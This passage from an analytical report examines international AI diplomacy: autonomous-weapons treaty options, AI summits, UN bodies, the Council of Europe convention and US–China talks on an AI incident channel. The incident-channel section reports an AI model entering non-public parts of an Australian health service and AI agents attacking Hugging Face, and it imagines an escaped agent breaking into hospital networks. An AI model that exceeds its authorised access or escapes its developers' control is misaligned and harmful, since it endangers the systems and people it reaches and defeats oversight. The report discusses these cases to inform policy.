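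Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It began talks outside the convention after a review conference failed to act in 2006, and governments adopted a ban in 2008.

### The case for leaving again

Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons can point out that most of the work is done. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told The Guardian that governments could negotiate an autonomous weapons treaty in 15 months. Governments could also restore what the United States and Russia removed in September. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva process stalled, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

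Diplomats who oppose this course say a ban would achieve little if it covered only countries that don't make the weapons (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021). The landmine treaty's record only partly supports this view. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States did not join the treaty but used almost no such mines for decades. Russia, however, has laid them extensively in Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The treaty seems to have restrained states best when they had little need for mines.

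Autonomous weapons are a harder case than mines. Mines were cheap, old and of limited value to the strongest armies, but those armies expect autonomy to give them an advantage. Mines are also easy to recognise, whereas a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. States that joined a treaty would have good reason to worry that a neighbour outside it was using weapons they had given up.

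A protocol agreed in Geneva might not solve this problem, because the United States and Russia could weaken the text during the negotiations and then decline to join. The opponents' argument is therefore strongest if the two powers would accept rules in Geneva that they would reject elsewhere. So far they have accepted only non-binding elements.

A separate treaty might still influence companies and smaller armies. Belgium's delegate told the expert group in March that commanders and arms manufacturers wanted clear rules, because courts could hold them responsible if a weapon went wrong. A manufacturer that sells to many countries might design its weapons to require human approval so that it could keep selling to those that had joined the treaty. But The Guardian reported that South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Britain also develop AI-based weapons and opposed a binding law in November. If they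 stayed out of the treaty too, manufacturers would face much less commercial pressure to comply.

Governments could also finish the text in Geneva and adopt it elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the end of a UN conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify. If one or two governments block a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028, its supporters could try to have the General Assembly adopt the text, which American and Russian diplomats would have helped to write.

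## AI at summits, the United Nations and the Council of Europe

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in one forum, but they discuss civilian AI in many. The most prominent are the UN General Assembly, a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the Council of Europe, where governments negotiated the first binding treaty on AI. Technology ministries and leaders' envoys have run most of the summits, while ambassadors have run the UN talks.

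### Four summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. His technology department organised it, and his two personal representatives prepared it with other governments: Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant who had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20. The Foreign Office had a smaller part. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, publicly defended the invitation to China, which sent a vice-minister of science and technology.

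In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain published the text on the first day of the summit, so officials must have negotiated it beforehand. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a diplomat who told Natorski that the Netherlands had also negotiated the outcome of a 2023 conference on military AI before the delegates reached The Hague. Britain has not published its drafts, so outsiders can't tell whether Black, the technology department or a foreign delegation proposed the reference to catastrophic harm.

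South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and their technology ministers chaired the ministerial talks. China attended but endorsed neither of the two texts that governments agreed there. Separately, sixteen companies promised that before the following summit they would publish plans for managing severe risks.

President Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive, as special envoy for the Paris summit of February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Natorski attributes both refusals to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The British government said instead that the text lacked practical detail on governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Both countries had changed leaders since Bletchley, which probably explains the refusals better than anything Bouverot's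 negotiators did or failed to do.

India's information technology ministry ran the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its declaration attracted the most signatures so far, including those of the United States, China and Britain. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, led the American delegation and said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The Indian negotiators still regained American support because the declaration was voluntary, committed the United States to little and mostly concerned spreading the benefits of AI.

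| Summit | Who led for the host | What governments adopted | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Technology department and the prime minister's representatives | Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | South Korean and British technology ministries | Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | The same | Ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU |
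| Paris, 2025 | The president's special envoy | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | More than 60 signatories |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Information technology ministry | Declaration on the benefits of AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations |

The summits seem to have had more effect through the work they started than through their declarations. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. Both institutes survived changes of government, though they were renamed without the word "safety". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the American institute agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

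It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the summits. Sunak had set up a testing team months before Bletchley. Several companies published risk plans after promising to do so in Seoul, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. The summits gave governments and companies a deadline, which may have made them act sooner. Most of the officials who did the work afterwards came from technology departments, although the State Department helped the Commerce Department host the first meeting of an international network of testing institutes in November 2024.

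### Two resolutions in 2024

Foreign ministries have more control at the UN, because their missions in New York negotiate the General Assembly's resolutions. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for development. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use and regulate AI. Both were adopted without a vote, and each government supported the other's text.

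However, Natorski found that European and other rich countries, along with a few African and Asian ones, were the first to sponsor the American resolution, while developing countries were the first to sponsor the Chinese one. Two "groups of friends" then formed to promote the ideas in the resolutions. The United States and Morocco led one group, with about 70 countries, and China and Zambia led the other, with about 80.

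Neither resolution created any obligations, but the Chinese-led group continued after the vote and delivered its own statement at a UN meeting in July 2026. American diplomats got the whole UN membership behind a text on safe AI in 2024. The next administration did not want to build on it, so their success had little lasting effect on American policy.

### The scientific panel

In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on technology, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details. The General Assembly adopted the result, Resolution 79/325, by consensus in August 2025.

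The resolution limits both bodies to civilian AI. The panel may assess evidence but not tell governments what to do. These limits probably made the resolution easier to accept, but the first prevents the panel from assessing military uses of AI, including some of the most dangerous.

Consensus ended when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members. In February 2026, 117 states voted for the list and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

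The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

### The first Global Dialogue

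Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They drafted the note on its themes and structure and led the consultations between governments, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution had already listed the subjects, which López and Tammsaar grouped into clusters such as "bridging AI divides" and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes even this grouping as part of a careful effort to keep every government on board. Most of that effort was private, so we can't yet tell which subjects the ambassadors left out or toned down.

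López was also chairing the UN's new cyber security body in 2026. That suggests other delegations trusted her, and perhaps also that few ambassadors are willing and able to do this work.

Although ambassadors chaired the meeting, technology officials did much of the talking. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) records that the director-general of the European Commission's technology department delivered the EU's speech. The White House science office spoke for the United States, according to Brookings. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had held a separate AI dialogue in Geneva a year earlier. Its co-chairs were Bouverot and Al Mesmar, the head of the United Arab Emirates' telecoms regulator, neither of whom was an ambassador. They described the discussions in their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025).

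Reports differ on how many people attended the 2026 Dialogue. The chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

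López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September, rather than a joint text negotiated by governments. They noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, looked for common ground in the speeches and found only one goal that most speakers shared, which was wider access to the technology. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The scholars found very little in the speeches about where governments could deal with threats to peace and security.

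The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Their job is harder than López and Tammsaar's because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance in time for a UN review in September 2027. The General Assembly has not authorised any Dialogues after this one, though the scientific panel has a three-year term.

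### American and Chinese positions on the UN

In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. In New Delhi he said that bureaucracy and central control would stop AI from improving people's lives. He was objecting to UN authority over AI, but American officials have still taken part in UN discussions.

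The Trump administration prefers smaller groups that it leads. Since December 2025 the State Department has coordinated Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Its June summit produced a statement in favour of AI-led growth, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. American diplomats are therefore still negotiating about AI, but mainly about supply chains and exports. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they could keep using the most advanced American models.

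China's government has consistently spoken in favour of a UN role. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and told suppliers of AI to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" and obey local laws. China's preferred UN institution would therefore probably leave each government free to control AI at home, including by censoring it.

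China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. China's foreign ministry was one of five national ministries and commissions that organised the conference there. Speakers at the Brookings meeting were unimpressed, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They thought China had helped developing countries more by releasing AI models that anyone can use than by making diplomatic commitments.

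Each government's position suits its interests. The United States has the leading AI companies and would have the most to lose if a UN majority could restrict them. China can win support from developing countries by backing the UN, and so far this has required little of it, since no UN body has asked to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, began negotiating an AI treaty in 2022. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the drafting committee, had the rank of ambassador but worked for Switzerland's communications office. The Council's 46 members took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, and it opened for signature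 at a conference of justice ministers that September.

The other negotiators made several concessions to keep the United States involved. Natorski reports that the most sensitive drafting took place in private because American officials did not want their positions made public. Campaign groups that had been observing the talks had to leave. This secrecy may have helped governments compromise, but outsiders can't reliably trace who proposed each clause as a result.

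The main dispute was whether the treaty should bind private companies. The United States wanted it to bind only public authorities, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. Under the final text, governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can choose between applying the treaty's rules and dealing with the risks in some other way. The treaty also exempts national security activities and excludes national defence and most research. It therefore largely fails to cover many of the situations that could lead to a catastrophe, such as an accident with a military system or a dangerous model still under development.

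These concessions won signatures. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. But the Trump administration's hostility to global governance makes American ratification unlikely, so the negotiators may have weakened the treaty for everyone to satisfy a government that will probably not ratify it.

But the flexible wording has helped with other countries. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt the treaty to national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

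Ratification takes longer. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. North Macedonia still had to compare its laws with the treaty before it could ratify. The European Parliament approved the EU's joining the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but EU governments then had to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Joining would change little inside the EU, which already has a much more detailed AI law. The treaty could make more difference in countries without such a law, provided they ratify it.

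### Which countries can take part

A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of the seven AI initiatives it examined outside the UN. Only the members of the G7 had joined all seven, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own. More countries have signed summit declarations since then, but a government can endorse a finished declaration without having sent anyone to negotiate it.

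Small diplomatic missions have trouble following even the talks that are open to everyone. For the master's thesis *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, Foloppe (2025) interviewed diplomats from Andorra, Malta, Latvia, Barbados, the Central African Republic and Nauru, all of which had five or fewer diplomats in Geneva. They said they each covered several subjects and had to choose between simultaneous meetings. They usually chose general discussions over technical ones. Some said that large delegations asked for their opinion only when they needed votes.

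Advice from home can also arrive too late. When delegates in Geneva start work at 9 a.m. in July, it is 3 a.m. in Barbados, and by 3 p.m. it is 1 a.m. the next day in Nauru. If a chair wants an answer within the hour, a diplomat from either country has to decide alone or say nothing.

Small missions cope partly by joining coalitions and sharing notes. A coalition gives them more influence, but they may have to support positions that matter little to them. About a fifth of the missions Foloppe approached agreed to an interview, and several that declined said they were too busy. The most overstretched missions may therefore be missing from the sample.

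The UN made this problem worse in July 2026 by holding the Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a long-running forum on the information society in Geneva in the same week. A mission with one technology diplomat could not have covered all three properly.

A few small states have nevertheless had considerable influence by chairing parts of the UN's work on AI, among them El Salvador, Estonia, Costa Rica and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Large powers may accept chairs from such countries because these countries aren't rivals in the technology. As chair, an ambassador who could never attend every meeting can write the agenda or the summary. But a chair needs to be in New York and have some staff, so this does not help most small missions.

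### What governments want from the talks

Before the Geneva meeting, organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

This doesn't mean governments consider AI safe. Most countries have no company that builds the most advanced models, so their ministers can do little about how developers test them. But a UN process might help these countries get training, data centres and affordable access. Governments may also have been telling the UN what they thought it could deliver.

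The ranking suggests what governments might want in return for supporting an agreement on dangerous AI. In the biological weapons talks, developing countries insisted on a section about peaceful cooperation before they would discuss compliance. A government that wants support for an AI incident rule may likewise have to offer computing power or training. Its diplomats could find out what each country wants, but the money would have to come from a finance or technology ministry. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments needed to fund their commitments and measure their progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

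### Preparation or empty text

Supporters of these forums argue that governments must learn how to negotiate about AI before they can agree on anything difficult. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* makes this case by comparing AI with nuclear security, climate and trade, where governments spent decades building up experienced negotiators, regular informal contact and institutional memory. The lab stands to benefit if governments accept this argument, because it offers to help them preserve knowledge when one host hands over to the next. But the problem is real, since each AI summit has had a different host and lead official, and the UN Dialogue has already changed both its chairs.

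There is some evidence of learning. Participants at the Brookings meeting thought that different forums were converging on a similar list of AI risks, partly because of the UN panel's report and the earlier report that came out of Bletchley. Bengio led the earlier report and co-chairs the panel, so the agreement between the two is less independent than it looks. The overlap fits Haas's account of how a network of experts can carry ideas between institutions. The American government helped launch the earlier report and voted against the panel, but both drew on much the same expertise.

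Sceptics of a global agreement on AI can quote the UN's own leaders. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The deputy head of the ITU said binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If they are right, diplomats could spend years negotiating wording while companies and a few powerful governments make the important decisions.

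Stokel-Walker describes a different objection, that diplomats may be in the wrong meetings. Engineers and companies write technical standards, including the tests that determine which AI systems count as safe. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for testing the large models behind products such as chatbots, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the work to put it into practice. China's government plans its participation in standards bodies carefully, while the Western executives who could send people often don't know what the ITU is, according to the chair of one of its study groups. Standards are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them, which limits the power of controlling these committees. But a country that wants influence over AI testing may gain more by sending two engineers to the ITU than two more diplomats to the Dialogue.

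The UN's cyber security talks suggest that the supporters and the sceptics could both be right. Diplomats there wrote norms that later negotiators used for years, but states kept attacking each other's networks. The AI forums could similarly provide wording for a later treaty without making anyone safer in the meantime. It is too early to tell whether they will, because no government has yet tried to turn the summit declarations or the Dialogue's summary into binding rules.

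## The United States–China talks on AI

Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two countries could matter more than a summit declaration with nearly 90 signatories. They have set up direct talks twice. In 2024 officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. In 2026 the talks went to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, who were already negotiating about tariffs.

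### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met for one day in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led a delegation that included officials responsible for science, industry and internet regulation.

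The meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. In August the Chinese government said a second round would follow at a suitable time, but none had taken place by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, the presidents agreed on one sentence, which affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Arms control officials had been working on the idea for years. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. Shortly before the Geneva talks, State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

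The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 commitment, which covered human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision about nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the president would still have kept the Lima promise, because a person made the decision. The public record doesn't show whether American negotiators tried to include the information a leader receives. Both sides also gave up little by making the promise, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war.

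### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Bessent and He set up the AI dialogue while preparing for the Washington summit. They met on 20 September, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* (2026). Bessent said officials would discuss in Shenzhen which dangers mattered most, and he mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who work for no government.

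China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first session had taken place during that week's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Those talks also covered tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce. According to Global Times, the ministry said four days later that Bessent and He would establish the dialogue under the existing trade channel and that the next session would take place before the end of November.

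The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said they would cover both risks and benefits.

Bessent described a more detailed agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri also wrote on the Chinese news site Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

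In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said he favoured reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times article. Bessent may have helped to change Trump's mind, or he may have been describing a policy that Trump had already approved in private.

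### What the presidents agreed about military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

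In its account of the talks, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump this, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi could therefore say later that he had expressed a general hope and accepted no military rule.

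Bessent also gave more than one version of the understanding in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. If a general approved an attack on a naval base by 300 drones that choose their own targets when they arrive, the attack would satisfy the second version but not the first, because nobody approved the drones' choices of target.

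The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how to check compliance. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, since a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds leaves much the same record as one who has studied it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents, which gives commanders a reason to keep human review short.

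A career arms control negotiator who remembered the SALT I dispute over missile silos would probably have asked which decisions the promise covered. But both countries' armed forces would have had to agree to a precise text. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and its supporters would have had good reason to resist a strict definition. If Bessent had insisted on one, he might have secured no promise at all.

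Unwritten understandings can be useful, such as the one on Cuba, which helped the Nixon administration. The Shenzhen understanding was less useful to the diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva that week, because it gave them no agreed wording to propose.

### Whether the November session took place

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met again by the end of November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants. It gave no source for the date. On 24 November, Caixin still described the session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced afterwards that the meeting took place or was cancelled.

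The silence is weak evidence of a delay, because China's commerce ministry usually reports such meetings quickly. It announced September's AI session within days. When officials from both countries discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the ministry reported it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* (2026). But the governments might want to keep a technical meeting about AI accidents quiet, or might count their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

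### What an incident channel needs

Bessent says the incident channel will let either government promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its AI models. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company escapes its developers' control and starts breaking into American hospital networks. American analysts trace the agent to China but can't tell whether the Chinese government sent it. A warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation, but only if the two governments had already settled several practical questions.

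Officials in Beijing would first need to know whether this incident was serious enough to report. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for deciding this, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack (summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

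A threshold for notification is hard to set. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached any patient's records. A rule covering every unauthorised intrusion would include this case, but might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully. If the rule covered only incidents in which people die, it would not apply to the hospital attack until someone had died. For two nuclear powers, a better test might be whether the other government could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

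A government also can't report an incident that the company involved hasn't noticed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A reporting deadline of 72 hours after the attack would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

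Somebody has to be on duty to receive the warning, understand it and wake a person who can act on it. Bessent and He can't do this themselves. The recipient must also be able to tell whether the message is genuine, which has become harder now that AI can imitate an official's voice. The hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 used teleprinters with coding equipment at each end. Written messages also gave translators time to get the words right.

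A channel is little use if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had agreed on a telephone link in 2008. If he had had a duty to reply, he might still have refused, but he would have broken a promise. Finally, officials need to rehearse. Operators of the Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour. A fuller exercise might reveal other problems, such as night-shift staff not having permission to give a foreign government information about an American company.

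| What the channel needs | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| A threshold for alerts | The phrase "serious incidents" and Bessent's examples of dangers |
| Named staff | The ministers who lead the dialogue, but not who would run the channel |
| Authentication | Apparently nothing |
| A duty to reply | No duty, and no account of what should happen after an alert |
| Rehearsal | Apparently nothing |

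The governments may have settled more than they have published. They have good reason to keep the authentication method secret, because the details could help a forger, but less reason to hide the threshold, since AI companies need to know what to report. The missing rules are not alarming after two months, given that the nuclear notification agreement came eight years after the hotline. But the hotline had a written agreement from the start, with an annex that specified the equipment and the route of the cable.

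### A finance minister as negotiator

The best argument for putting Bessent in charge is that he can carry out what he agrees to. Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote a rule on advanced chips that the Commerce Department issued in November. Center had no comparable control over anything China wanted. On the Chinese side, a vice premier has far more authority over economic and technology ministries than the head of a foreign ministry department does.

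The Treasury also has some relevant experience. In August 2024 it exchanged letters with China's central bank on whom to contact during a financial crisis, and an AI incident channel would require something similar. Markets, like software, can fail within minutes and across borders, so finance officials are used to needing an answer before the next morning.

The pace of the 2026 talks supports this argument. Bessent and He agreed on a dialogue, held the first session and committed their governments to an incident channel within about a week. In 2024 it took six months to arrange one meeting, and no second meeting followed.

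| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | White House and State Department officials | Treasury secretary |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry department head | Vice premier |
| Known sessions | One | One |
| Incident channel | None | Agreed, but its rules are not public |
| Presidents' commitment | Human control over nuclear use | Human involvement in military decisions |
| Form of the commitment | In both governments' written accounts | Bessent's interview |

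However, a minister's personal authority can disappear when he leaves office or falls out with the president. A written text doesn't guarantee that a government will keep a commitment, but it makes the commitment harder to deny. An American official in 2029 could show a Chinese counterpart the sentence from Lima, but would have only a recording of Bessent on CNBC as evidence of what was said in Shenzhen.

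Bessent's other duties could also disrupt the AI dialogue. The November rule, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and to rented computing power abroad, came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On the day of the meeting, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed a series of new American economic restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels* (2026). If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue may collapse with them, because the same people run both. Officials on either side might also use the dialogue as leverage, for instance by delaying work on the incident channel until the other side makes a concession on tariffs.

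Foreign ministries can break off talks for reasons unrelated to the talks themselves. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi still agreed with Biden in Lima four months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that leaders can agree on a narrow commitment when official talks have stopped.

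Specialists might also have stopped Bessent from making a careless claim. He said in the November interview that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, although in September he had blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. An official who publicly assumes that every attack is Chinese may find it harder to convince Beijing that he would treat a warning about an accident fairly.

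The dialogue will need technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even these. If Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, he will need help from the Commerce Department, which houses the American government's AI testing institute. He had criticised the department that month for failing to put Megaspeed International on a trade blacklist. Asked about disagreements in the cabinet, he said that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

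The two sets of talks differed in too many ways to show whether Bessent was a better choice than the State Department. The Geneva talks took place in the last year of Biden's presidency, so the Chinese government had reason to wait for his successor. Trump and Xi had a trade truce to protect and met three times in seven months. AI had also become much more capable, and both governments had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a runaway system might do. The two governments might have agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 whoever led the talks. Moving the dialogue from the Treasury to the State Department under the same presidents would be a fairer test, though something else would probably change too.

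### What foreign ministries still do

China's foreign ministry published the Chinese account of what the presidents agreed in September and again in November, though it did not lead the 2026 dialogue. Its officials therefore had some influence over which promises China has acknowledged in writing. If they left out a military commitment that Xi had made, they presumably had his approval, though an official may have suggested the omission.

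The State Department could provide a staff on duty all night, which Bessent's channel seems to lack. Under a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union, it runs a centre that exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons 24 hours a day. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same link for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The warning arrived, but it is hard to know whether it changed what Russia did.

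The department has less to offer on AI itself. The envoy's office that Center led in 2024 lost all its civil servants in the 2025 layoffs, so few people there may remember what the Chinese delegation said in Geneva. It still has arms control lawyers and negotiators who know how to write a notification rule. In 1971 the delegations to the SALT talks worked out the agreement on nuclear accidents while Kissinger and Dobrynin bargained over the main deal in their back channel. Bessent and He could likewise settle the politics themselves and ask diplomats and engineers to write the threshold, the duty to reply and the schedule of exercises.
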